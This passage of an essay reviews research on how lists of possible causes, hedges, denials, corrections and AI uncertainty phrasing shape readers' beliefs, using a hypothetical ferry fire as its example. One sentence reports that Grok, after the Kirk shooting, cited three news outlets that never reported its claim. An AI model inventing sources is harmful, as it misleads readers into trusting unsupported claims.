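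Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those who saw all five conditions. Doctors don't normally order this scan for sinusitis.

A chatbot might write, "Many things can cause a ferry fire, including an overheated battery." Like the sentence about sinusitis, this is true, leaves the question open, and names one possibility. The students had read that the information was limited and that many diagnoses were possible, yet the examples in the sentence still affected whether they wanted to investigate further. Deciding whether to get a scan is fairly close to a reader's decision to open another source or stop looking, because both are decisions about whether to find out more.

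The experiment had no group that saw the sentence without examples, so it cannot show whether naming only sinusitis put students off the scan or naming the four more serious conditions persuaded some of them to order it. The difference was only about nine students, if the groups were equal in size. Still, the experiment shows that a list can affect what people do as well as the probabilities they report.

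Some of these effects may arise because people take the mention of a possibility as a hint that it is likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this could contribute but don't think it fully explains the effects. The heart-attack experts, for instance, knew that other physicians were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to treat their own question as a hint.

### Evidence that fits every cause

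Early reports about an accident are often consistent with several explanations. Smoke from the ferry's lower deck could come from a battery, a fuel leak, arson or a cooking fire. If the smoke is equally likely under all four, it shouldn't change a reader's estimates of which one caused it.

Koehler and colleagues found that such evidence can still raise every estimate. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that certain students had each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each of these students, participants learned one course the student had taken and judged the probability of one major. Across the questions, every participant judged all four majors for each of four courses.

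The probabilities of the four majors should add up to 100%, but only seven of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. Totals were higher for statistics and Western civilisation, which seemed typical of all four majors, than for French literature and modern physics, which seemed typical of none. Participants found each major more probable when the evidence fitted it well, even though that evidence also fitted the alternatives well.

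The researchers explain this with a discounting factor, *w*. When a person judges one cause, the support for all the others together is *w* times the total they would have if the person considered them separately. A smaller *w* therefore means more neglect. In their model, *w* falls as the support for the cause being judged rises:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

The constant *b* sets how quickly this happens. The idea is that someone with a promising explanation makes less effort to think through the alternatives.

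Suppose four causes of the ferry fire each have a support of 2, and *b* is 0.1. Then *w* is 0.8, and a reader who considers only the battery gives it 2 / (2 + 0.8 × 6), or 29%. New reports then raise the support for every cause to 5, so *w* falls to 0.5. The reader's estimate for the battery rises to 5 / (5 + 0.5 × 15), or 40%. If the reader judged each of the four causes separately in this way, each would get 40%, for a total of 160%.

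The model fitted the data well in all five experiments. In one of them, people judged how likely suspects in two crime stories were to be guilty, a task similar to judging who set fire to a ferry. A person who asks a chatbot about one rumour at a time could find each rumour more convincing as general reports about the fire accumulate. Making the estimates add up to 100% would keep the total from rising, but few people do that while reading the news.

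### When naming an example lowers the estimate

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) found that naming parts of a category can make it seem less probable, contrary to what support theory predicts. In one example, participants read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Depending on the version, they judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three describe the same possibility, but a child like Sarah seems much more likely to hate tarantulas than horses.

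The researchers gave eight questions of this kind to 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. They left one out of the analysis because the students disagreed with them about which example was more typical.

| Wording of the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example, such as tarantulas | 57.3% |
| Untypical example, such as horses | 44.6% |

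Typical examples made almost no difference to the estimate, but untypical ones lowered it by more than 11 percentage points. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people also judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less probable than "death from a natural cause". With only seven questions, some of the results were less clear when the researchers compared questions instead of people, so the evidence for a general rule is weaker than it looks from the averages.

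One explanation is that people sometimes average the support of the examples instead of adding it up. Suppose a reader thinks of electrical faults and galley fires, and so gives "something else" a support of 4 and the battery a support of 3. The battery's probability is then 3/7, or 43%. The chatbot then writes "something else, such as a lightning strike", and the reader gives lightning a support of 1. Adding the two values raises "something else" to 5 and lowers the battery's probability to 38%, while averaging them lowers "something else" to 2.5 and raises the battery's probability to 55%. A far-fetched example could therefore make the leading rumour more convincing.

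These results don't necessarily contradict the ones from the doctors. The doctors with the long list gave each diagnosis its own probability, and the researchers added these up. The students gave a single estimate for the whole category, and support theory predicts a smaller effect in that case. The effect may also depend on whether the example is new to the person. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point to an experiment in which people judged "the trial will not result in a guilty verdict" less probable than "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", perhaps because they hadn't thought of a hung jury until someone mentioned it.

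Naming an example is therefore most likely to raise a reader's estimate for "something else" when the example is plausible and the reader had overlooked it. For the ferry, an electrical fault might be such an example. Naming a plausible cause that readers already have in mind may barely change the estimate, and naming an implausible one may lower it.

### How a longer list can reduce overconfidence

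If naming more causes lowers a reader's estimate for the first one, a longer list could help a reader who is too sure of it. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors compare equally specific diagnoses, instead of setting one named diagnosis against a vague "anything else", and they think spelling out the alternatives may reduce overconfidence.

Research with mock jurors supports the idea that a concrete alternative weakens belief in the main explanation. In four experiments for a dissertation, Niedermeier asked people to decide a lawsuit against a bus company accused of killing a dog. Participants generally ruled against the company less often when they could easily imagine another explanation for the dog's death.

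For the ferry, this is a reason to list several causes instead of blaming the battery alone, since a longer list can correct readers' overconfidence in one explanation. But if the list includes arson, readers may take arson more seriously than the evidence justifies because it is easy to imagine, even though that is little evidence that it happened.

### Why explaining a cause makes it more convincing

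Chatbots often describe how each cause on a list would work. For example, the second ferry answer includes "fuel leaking onto hot machinery", and a longer version might describe how the vapour ignites and the fire spreads through the engine room.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility and then judged whether it was true. They generally became more confident in it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe an example from the 1976 US presidential election. People who had imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than did people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning, although neither group had learned anything new about the voters by imagining a result. Koriat and colleagues add that just naming a future event can make it seem more likely, and that the effect is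 especially strong when people imagine or explain the event.

Koehler argues that to explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true. They then look at the evidence from that point of view and ask how well the explanation accounts for it. Meanwhile, they pay less attention to other explanations and may search for different information. Someone who has just worked out how a battery could burn a ferry might next search for "ferry battery fire" and find more about batteries.

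People in these experiments did the explaining or imagining themselves, whereas a chatbot's reader only reads. According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should produce the effect, so following a chatbot's explanation could do the same, perhaps more weakly. If so, the amount of detail given for each cause also matters. A chatbot usually has more to write about a well-understood mechanism than an obscure one, and the extra detail could make that cause more convincing even without any evidence from this fire.

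Reading a claim without any explanation can also have an effect, though the evidence suggests it is small. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, gave people a history quiz and told them that some of its statements were true and some false. One false statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Later in the same session, participants rated other statements, including a true one that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003.

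Seeing a false statement in the quiz shifted people's ratings slightly towards what it implied. In the first experiment, the main effect was about a third as large as when the researchers presented the false statements as facts, and its margin of error reached zero. A second experiment found a clearer effect. Familiarity alone can't explain this pattern, because it should make every related statement seem truer, including those the quiz statements contradicted.

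By the same logic, someone who reads "arson" in a list of possible causes might be slightly more inclined to believe things that would follow from it, such as that the police are looking for a suspect. However, Hadjichristidis and colleagues had some students memorise a list of words that included the examples before answering, and this made no difference to the estimates when the question itself didn't mention the examples. So seeing a word is probably not enough, and what people do with it may matter more.

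### Whether the order matters

A reader may see a chatbot's explanation before forming a view of their own. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) describes an experiment in which 40 students, the advisors, guessed the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Each advisor was paired with two other students. One made their own guess before seeing the advisor's, and the other saw the advisor's guess first. Everyone then judged how likely it was that the true year fell within a fixed range around the advisor's guess.

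Students who had seen the advisor's guess first were more confident that it was accurate, though the order shouldn't have affected their confidence, because by then both students in a pair had seen the same guess from the same advisor. The students who had seen it first also made guesses closer to it. In another experiment, this happened even when the researchers asked for people's "own" estimate separately from a final one that could take the advice into account.

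Koehler and Beauregard call this an *illusion of confirmation*. The advice influences what people think of as their independent opinion, and they then treat the agreement as a sign that the advice is good. Someone who reads that a battery probably caused the fire might think they would have guessed the same, and become more confident as a result. The advisors in this study were other students guessing years, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a chatbot's explanation of an accident.

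The experiment compared advice before and after a person's own guess, and did not test the order of items in a list. Koehler and colleagues varied the order in which people judged the probabilities of different majors and found no systematic effect, but those people were answering separate questions. A researcher could test whether people think the battery is a more likely cause when a chatbot lists it first by showing them the same ferry answer with its causes in random order and asking how likely each cause is, and how likely "something else" is.

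## How readers understand hedges, questions and denials

A chatbot could name one cause and hedge it instead of listing several, as in "A battery may have caused the fire." This sentence is hard to fault because it is true as long as a battery could have started the fire. But readers have to decide for themselves how much doubt "may" expresses, and they might also assume the chatbot had a reason to mention a battery.

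### Turning a word into a probability

In everyday use, words like "likely" and "unlikely" have no agreed value, so readers supply their own. In *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) give the hypothetical example of one person taking "quite unlikely" to mean 5% and another taking it to mean 20%. If a chatbot called arson "quite unlikely", the second person would think arson four times as probable as the first person would.

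The probability readers infer from a hedge also depends on what they already expect. A "likely" snowstorm may suggest a higher probability in Minnesota, where snow is common, than in Missouri. Similarly, someone who has just watched videos of burning e-bikes might take "a battery may have caused the fire" to mean a higher probability than a marine engineer would.

Phrases that fit the same probability can also direct readers' attention differently. A doctor who mentions a "small chance" of a complication draws attention to the possibility that it will happen, while one who calls it "highly unlikely" expresses doubt, though both could have the same number in mind. Similarly, "a battery may have caused the fire" and "nobody has shown that a battery caused the fire" are both compatible with a probability of 20%, but the first directs readers towards the battery as the cause and the second directs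 them away from it.

A percentage removes the vagueness, but people can still react to the same percentage differently. Flugstad and Windschitl describe an earlier experiment about a traveller whose doctor gave her a 30% chance of developing a disease related to malaria. People were more certain that she would get it if they read that she was going to India rather than Hawaii. The doctor's estimate was for that trip, so the destination should have made no difference.

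In their own first experiment, 126 psychology students imagined that they needed surgery. They read about five factors that affected the outcome, and then read the doctor's estimate that, "given all these factors", the surgery had a 10% or 20% chance of failing. Four of the five factors were favourable for half the students, and four were unfavourable for the rest. The table shows how optimistic the students felt on a scale from 1 to 9.

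| Factors the doctor mentioned | 10% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly favourable | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Mostly unfavourable | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The choice of factors changed the students' optimism by about 1.2 points, while doubling the risk changed it by only about 0.5. The doctor had already taken the factors into account, so the students were in effect counting them twice. They reported feelings rather than probabilities, so they may still have accepted the doctor's number. For the ferry, this suggests that readers could feel quite differently about "a 20% chance that a battery started it" depending on whether the next three sentences describe how batteries catch fire or give reasons for doubt.

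### Why a mention can count as evidence

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to say only things that are relevant and that they have good reason to believe. If a friend who works at the port tells you that a battery may have caused a fire there, you will probably assume that your friend has heard something. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) apply this reasoning to leading questions in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. They propose that people who overhear a leading question infer that the questioner had evidence for asking it, and so treat the question as a kind of evidence.

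This can be a sensible inference. Say a reader starts with a credence of 20% in the battery. They think that a well-informed speaker would mention batteries 90% of the time if a battery was the cause and 30% of the time if it wasn't. After hearing a mention, their credence should be:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%

These invented numbers illustrate that mentioning a possibility is evidence for it only if the speaker is more likely to mention it when it is true. If a chatbot mentions batteries in 90% of its answers about ferry fires, whatever the cause, the 30% in the formula becomes 90% and the reader's credence should stay at 20%.

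Readers usually can't tell why a chatbot mentions a possible cause. After a ferry fire, it might mention a battery because investigators are examining one, because a search returned fifteen copies of the same post, or because articles about ferry fires often mention batteries. A reader who treats the chatbot like a friend reporting from the port will give the mention the same weight in all three cases.

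### Headlines that ask or deny

In 1981 Daniel Wegner and three other psychologists published experiments on *innuendo*, or suggesting something damaging without asserting it. They showed people newspaper headlines about various individuals, including a statement that a man was linked with the Mafia, a question about whether he was, and a denial that he was.

*There was not, they did not*, a later paper on how people remember denials, reports that the participants thought worse of someone after reading a question or a denial than after reading a neutral headline. It adds that questions and denials may do as much harm as a direct accusation. *The Future of Action Video Games in Psychological Research and Application* cites the same experiments to explain the effect of headlines about harmful games. It reports that the effect in the experiments was only slightly weaker when the source had a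 bad reputation.

If this carries over to chatbots, attributing a rumour to "people online" may do little to protect readers from it. The risk is greatest when the rumour names a person. After the Kirk shooting, a chatbot could have written that no official had identified the retired banker in Toronto as the suspect. That would have been accurate, but would also have introduced his name to readers who had never heard the accusation.

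Wegner's experiments measured impressions of people, so the results don't show how much a hedged mention of a battery or a fuel leak would change someone's belief that it caused an event. The experiments also used headlines, which give little context, whereas a chatbot can explain where a rumour came from.

It may also matter who raised the subject. If a chatbot says that no official has mentioned arson, a user who asked "Was it arson?" knows why the word appears, but a user who asked only what caused the fire could wonder why the chatbot brought it up. By Grice's reasoning, the reply should suggest arson more strongly to the second user, though Wegner's headlines can't confirm this because nobody had asked for them.

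An answer can also suggest a cause without naming it. *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018) describes University of Exeter research that found news coverage can lead people to false beliefs just by implying connections, for instance by quoting people who question a company's motives. A chatbot that followed "investigators have not named a cause" with a paragraph about the ferry company's recent insurance claim would do something similar, even if every fact in the paragraph was correct. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports that such suggestions may also be harder to correct than stated errors.

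### Corrections that repeat the claim

Denials raise a further problem when they come from the source that made the claim. A reader who assumes that the source is honest and sensible has to work out why it would make a claim and then withdraw it, and may conclude that the claim had some basis.

Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested this idea in *The Implications of Corrections*. They gave 116 students at the University of Michigan 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. For most of the students, the fifth report relayed a police message about cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. The eleventh report either corrected this message in one of four ways or left it uncorrected. Another group read from the start that the closet was empty, and never read about paint or gas.

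After a ten-minute break, the students answered nine questions such as "What could have caused the toxic fumes?" The researchers counted the answers that were consistent with carelessly stored paint or gas.

| What the students had read | Average number of such answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about paint or gas | 0.70 |
| Correction: a truckers' strike had stopped the delivery of paint and gas | 1.74 |
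| Correction: the closet had held coffee and soda | 1.85 |
| Correction: the closet had been empty | 2.16 |
| Correction: the closet had been empty, and there had never been paint or gas anywhere on the premises | 3.16 |
| No correction | 4.05 |

Almost all the students who read a correction (96%) showed that they had noticed it, yet they still gave more of these answers than students who had never read about the paint. The two corrections that explained the mistake worked better, taken together, than the two plain denials. The strike, for example, explains why someone might have believed there was paint in the closet.

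The most forceful denial had the worst result of the four. Bush and colleagues had predicted that it would do no better than the simple denial, because a speaker who insists without adding a reason can sound doubtful. But each group had only about 19 students, and the difference between the two denials could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The forceful denial's poor result also accounts for much of the explanations' advantage, since they beat the simple denial by only 0.3 to 0.4 answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a claim still influences people after it is denied than that a forceful denial increases that influence.

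A chatbot can sometimes explain where a rumour came from, but only if it has found this out. From "People began blaming a battery after someone posted a video of a different ship", the reader learns why the battery came up. They wouldn't learn this from "there is no evidence that it was a battery".

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

A company might worry that users will stop trusting a chatbot that admits what it doesn't know. Researchers have tested a similar worry about official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming.

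Everyone who read about unemployment saw an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that estimate, another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". The other two topics had matching versions. The table combines all three topics, and the trust ratings run from 1 to 7.

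| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty in both the verbal statement and the range. The verbal statement lowered their trust in the number by one point and their trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The range had no clear effect on either.

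Readers paid much less attention to how large the uncertainty was. In the second experiment, people who read that the figure could be "a lot higher or lower" did not see it as clearly more uncertain than people who read "slightly higher or lower". Readers who have nothing to compare a hedge with may learn from it only that some doubt exists.

A single hedging word conveyed even less. In the third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues described a fall in unemployment as "116,000", "an estimated 116,000" or "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)", among other versions. Readers thought the "estimated" figure no more uncertain than the plain number. Adding the margin of error made them see the figure as more uncertain and trust it less. "Around" also failed to convey uncertainty in the fourth experiment, which used migration figures. People with negative views of immigration trusted those figures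 less overall, but they reacted to the hedges much as everyone else did.

The researchers ran the fifth experiment with BBC News, using a live article of 15 October 2019 which reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Visitors were randomly shown "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them took part in a short survey. The version with the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain than the plain version did, and "estimated" alone had no clear effect. Neither wording changed trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The respondents had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians a great deal, so less trusting readers might have reacted differently.

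A follow-up by some of the same researchers found smaller effects in the same direction. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement lowered trust in the people behind the number, by 0.12 points.

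In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, the verbal statement again reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Neither study found that admitting uncertainty increased trust in the source, although Kerr and colleagues cite research on earthquake and climate projections that did.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers can reasonably rely less on a figure after learning that it is uncertain. If a chatbot repeats an unsupported claim about a battery, its readers should trust that claim less. A company would have more reason to worry if readers stopped trusting the chatbot in general, but in these experiments trust in the source fell only a little or not at all. However, the sources were official reports and government statisticians, and people may judge an AI's admissions of uncertainty differently.

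The researchers recommend giving a best estimate with a range. A chatbot could do this for the number of people injured, if officials have published one, but possible causes such as a battery and a fuel leak don't form a range. The closest equivalent might be a share of past cases, such as "batteries caused two of ten comparable fires". These experiments also did not test an answer that gives no estimate, like the third ferry answer's "Investigators have not named a cause."

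### Whether a hedge survives memory and retelling

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer may describe it to a colleague hours later, and the colleague will hear the hedge only if the reader remembers it and repeats it. The evidence on this is indirect, because most of it concerns denials rather than hedges.

Weigel (2007), in *Hit or Myth*, describes experiments by Ruth Mayo, a psychologist at the Hebrew University, which suggest that many people forget the "not" in a denial over time. *There was not, they did not* gives the example of a politician who denies beating his wife, cheating on her and abusing alcohol. The paper argues that he would have done better not to comment, because once the public has forgotten the denials, only the accusations remain. A chatbot can stay silent about a rumour the user hasn't mentioned, but it can hardly ignore a direct question.

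Forgetting a hedge does less damage than forgetting a "not", because it makes a claim stronger rather than turning a denial into an accusation. A forgotten hedge may also be harder to notice, since "a battery caused the fire" still sounds like the chatbot's "a battery may have caused the fire".

The warehouse experiment offers a little evidence about hedges. In their message, the police said only that they had "reports" of paint and gas in the closet. Students who read no correction gave an average of 3.95 answers that treated the paint or gas as being there, and only 0.11 that expressed doubt or reinterpreted the claim.

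The questions encouraged these unhedged answers, so they don't necessarily show that the hedge disappeared within an hour. Someone who remembers that the police only had reports could still answer "burning paint" when asked what *could* have caused the fumes. Students who had read a correction gave more qualified answers, such as "if there was paint", so people can keep some doubt in their own wording. But after the simple denial, about five in six of the answers that relied on the paint or gas were unqualified.

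None of these experiments passed a message from one person to the next. To measure how often hedges are lost in retelling, researchers could give the first person in a chain "A battery may have caused the fire", ask each person to retell it to another, and count how many versions still contain a hedge. They could compare this with "Investigators have not named a cause." Shortening the first sentence can easily turn it into a claim that the battery caused the fire. The second might fare better, because even if someone drops the "not", it still blames nothing in particular.

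### How different readers might take "may have"

To a reader who knows nothing about the fire, "A battery may have caused the fire" may sound almost as certain as "A battery caused the fire". In the experiments on statistics, single words such as "estimated" and "around" had almost no effect on readers. Kerr and colleagues also describe a study in which "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. These experiments used numbers and arguments, though, and readers might notice "may" more in a short answer about an accident.

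Someone who has seen posts blaming a battery might take the sentence as confirmation, because the chatbot seems to be an independent source. But if the chatbot's answer came from those posts, it gives the reader no new evidence. Knowing where the chatbot found the claim would help this reader more than a stronger hedge.

A marine engineer would probably be less affected. They already know that batteries and many other things on a ferry can burn, so they learn almost nothing from "may". They might notice that the answer doesn't mention the investigation and look for a statement from the investigators. A passenger booked on the next sailing may lack this background and could decide whether to board based on that one sentence.

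## Experiments on confident and uncertain AI answers

The studies of headlines, police messages and official statistics tested statements by people or institutions. Readers may take a chatbot's hedge differently because they may have different ideas about what software knows and why it would admit doubt. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI answers that differ in their hedges, explanations, links or displays of uncertainty, and recording whether people agree with the answers or check them.

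### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers, and a fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions. Of the three groups that saw AI answers, one saw only plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so readers could not use them to tell whether an answer was right.

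| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | n/a | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges lowered agreement by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine. The impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance. People without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement is how often they happened to give the same ones. They were also the most accurate group, but the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, much more often than current chatbots are on most factual questions.

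People did much less of their own research when they had an AI answer. Those without AI reported using a web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw plain AI answers. First-person hedges partly reversed this. In the group that saw them, people did their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers). Impersonal hedges didn't have this effect, and neither kind changed how trustworthy people found the system. So a company has some reason to worry about a chatbot that often writes "I'm not sure", though the people in this experiment saw hedges on half of the system's answers.

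People read the two kinds of hedge somewhat differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). "It's not clear" is therefore the more accurate hedge for an unresolved event, because it suggests that the evidence is lacking, but it had the weaker effect on agreement. Both hedges introduced a guess, whereas Answer C about the ferry reports that investigators have not named a cause and gives readers no guess to agree with.

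### When hedging costs accuracy

A hedge can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The table shows how often people's own answers were correct.

| Hedge | AI right: without hedge | AI right: with hedge | AI wrong: without hedge | AI wrong: with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
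| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. The first-person hedge had smaller effects in both directions, which seems odd because it had a larger effect on the group as a whole. One possible explanation is that people in the first-person group became warier of the system in general. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, they got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw a hedge.

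Whether random hedging helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If *r* is the share of right answers, the change in people's accuracy from hedging an answer is:

change = (1 − *r*) × gain when the AI is wrong − *r* × loss when the AI is right

For the impersonal hedge and an AI that is right half the time, this gives 0.5 × 15.2 − 0.5 × 11.7, or a gain of about 2 points. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, it gives 0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7, or a loss of about 9 points. The second figure is only a rough guide, since people would probably react differently to a more reliable system. It still shows that a company can't simply hedge every answer, because hedges help when they appear mostly on wrong answers.

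A reader who doubts a correct medical answer loses knowledge that was available. Doubt does much less harm on the first morning of the ferry case, because readers have no good reason to believe the claim about the battery.

### How much the choice of phrase matters

Some opening phrases deter people from relying on an AI answer far more than others do. *Relying on the Unreliable* used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers with different openings.

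| Opening of the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

An answer that began with "most likely" got 84%, the same as "I am sure". A chatbot answer such as "It was most likely a battery" may therefore have much the same effect as "I am sure it was a battery". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

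The 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is far below the result in the medical experiment, where people agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a similar first-person hedge. Part of the difference is that the medical experiment measured agreement, and much of that wasn't reliance on the AI, since people without AI reached the same yes-or-no answers 58% of the time. The medical answers also included supporting details and links, while the trivia phrases came with little other text. A hedge at the start of a long, well-sourced paragraph about ferry batteries may have much less effect than the same hedge alone.

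### What people think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of that extra text. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right. Each person saw either 40 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or 40 short trivia questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

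The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They used the AUROC score to measure how well this confidence and people's estimates each separated right answers from wrong ones. Random guessing gets a score of 0.5.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
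| GPT-4o version | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was useful for identifying wrong answers, but the default explanations conveyed little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated how accurate the answers were. The researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Some of this overestimation could reflect people's experience of chatbots doing better on ordinary questions, but that wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

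In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest contained only the answer and the opening phrase, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest).

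In the ferry example, a chatbot could therefore undo some of the effect of "I'm not sure" by adding three sentences about how batteries overheat. Answer C is also long, which might make readers more confident in it, but its claim is that no one has named a cause.

Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing data to simulate hedges that matched the models' internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which a person had happened to see "not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" with a medium one, or "sure" with a high one. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges were consistently informative, and people might learn to rely more on such hedges.

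Better hedges did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A reader in the ferry case, however, only needs to believe the battery theory less strongly, not to find a better answer.

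### Explanations, sources and links

An explanation can make people accept an answer whether or not it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw a mix of correct and incorrect answers, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

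Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources also increased reliance on correct answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Both made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. The drop in follow-up questions is one of the closer measures of early stopping in this research, and it suggests that a well-explained answer about batteries could keep a reader from asking more questions even if it is wrong.

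People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, the researchers had not added these contradictions at random. Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers happened to contain them, so something else about those three questions could also have reduced reliance. Rumours about a fire can also be consistent with each other but unsupported, such as "a battery overheated" and "the fire began on the lower deck".

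People's general beliefs about AI can affect whether they notice such problems. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented AI models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up study of 604 people, the machine video reduced reliance on logically inconsistent answers.

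Links can also raise trust without helping readers check the answer. In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The nine searches included contested policy questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

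People trusted the same text less when the researchers presented it as AI-generated than as ordinary search results. References and links increased trust in the AI answers, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken or the references invented. Links raised trust more among people with less education. Grok's reply about the Kirk shooting named three news outlets that had never reported its claim, and these results suggest that readers may accept such false sourcing.

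These findings seem to conflict with the result that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers because the experiments measured different things. In the 2025 study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people had to find a correct answer, so they had a reason to open the sources and could learn from a working one that the AI was wrong. Li and Aral asked people to rate a text, which they could do after seeing only that it had links. People reading the news are probably more like Li and Aral's participants. Even in the 2024 medical experiment, where checking could improve their answers, people clicked a link on only about a third of the questions. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

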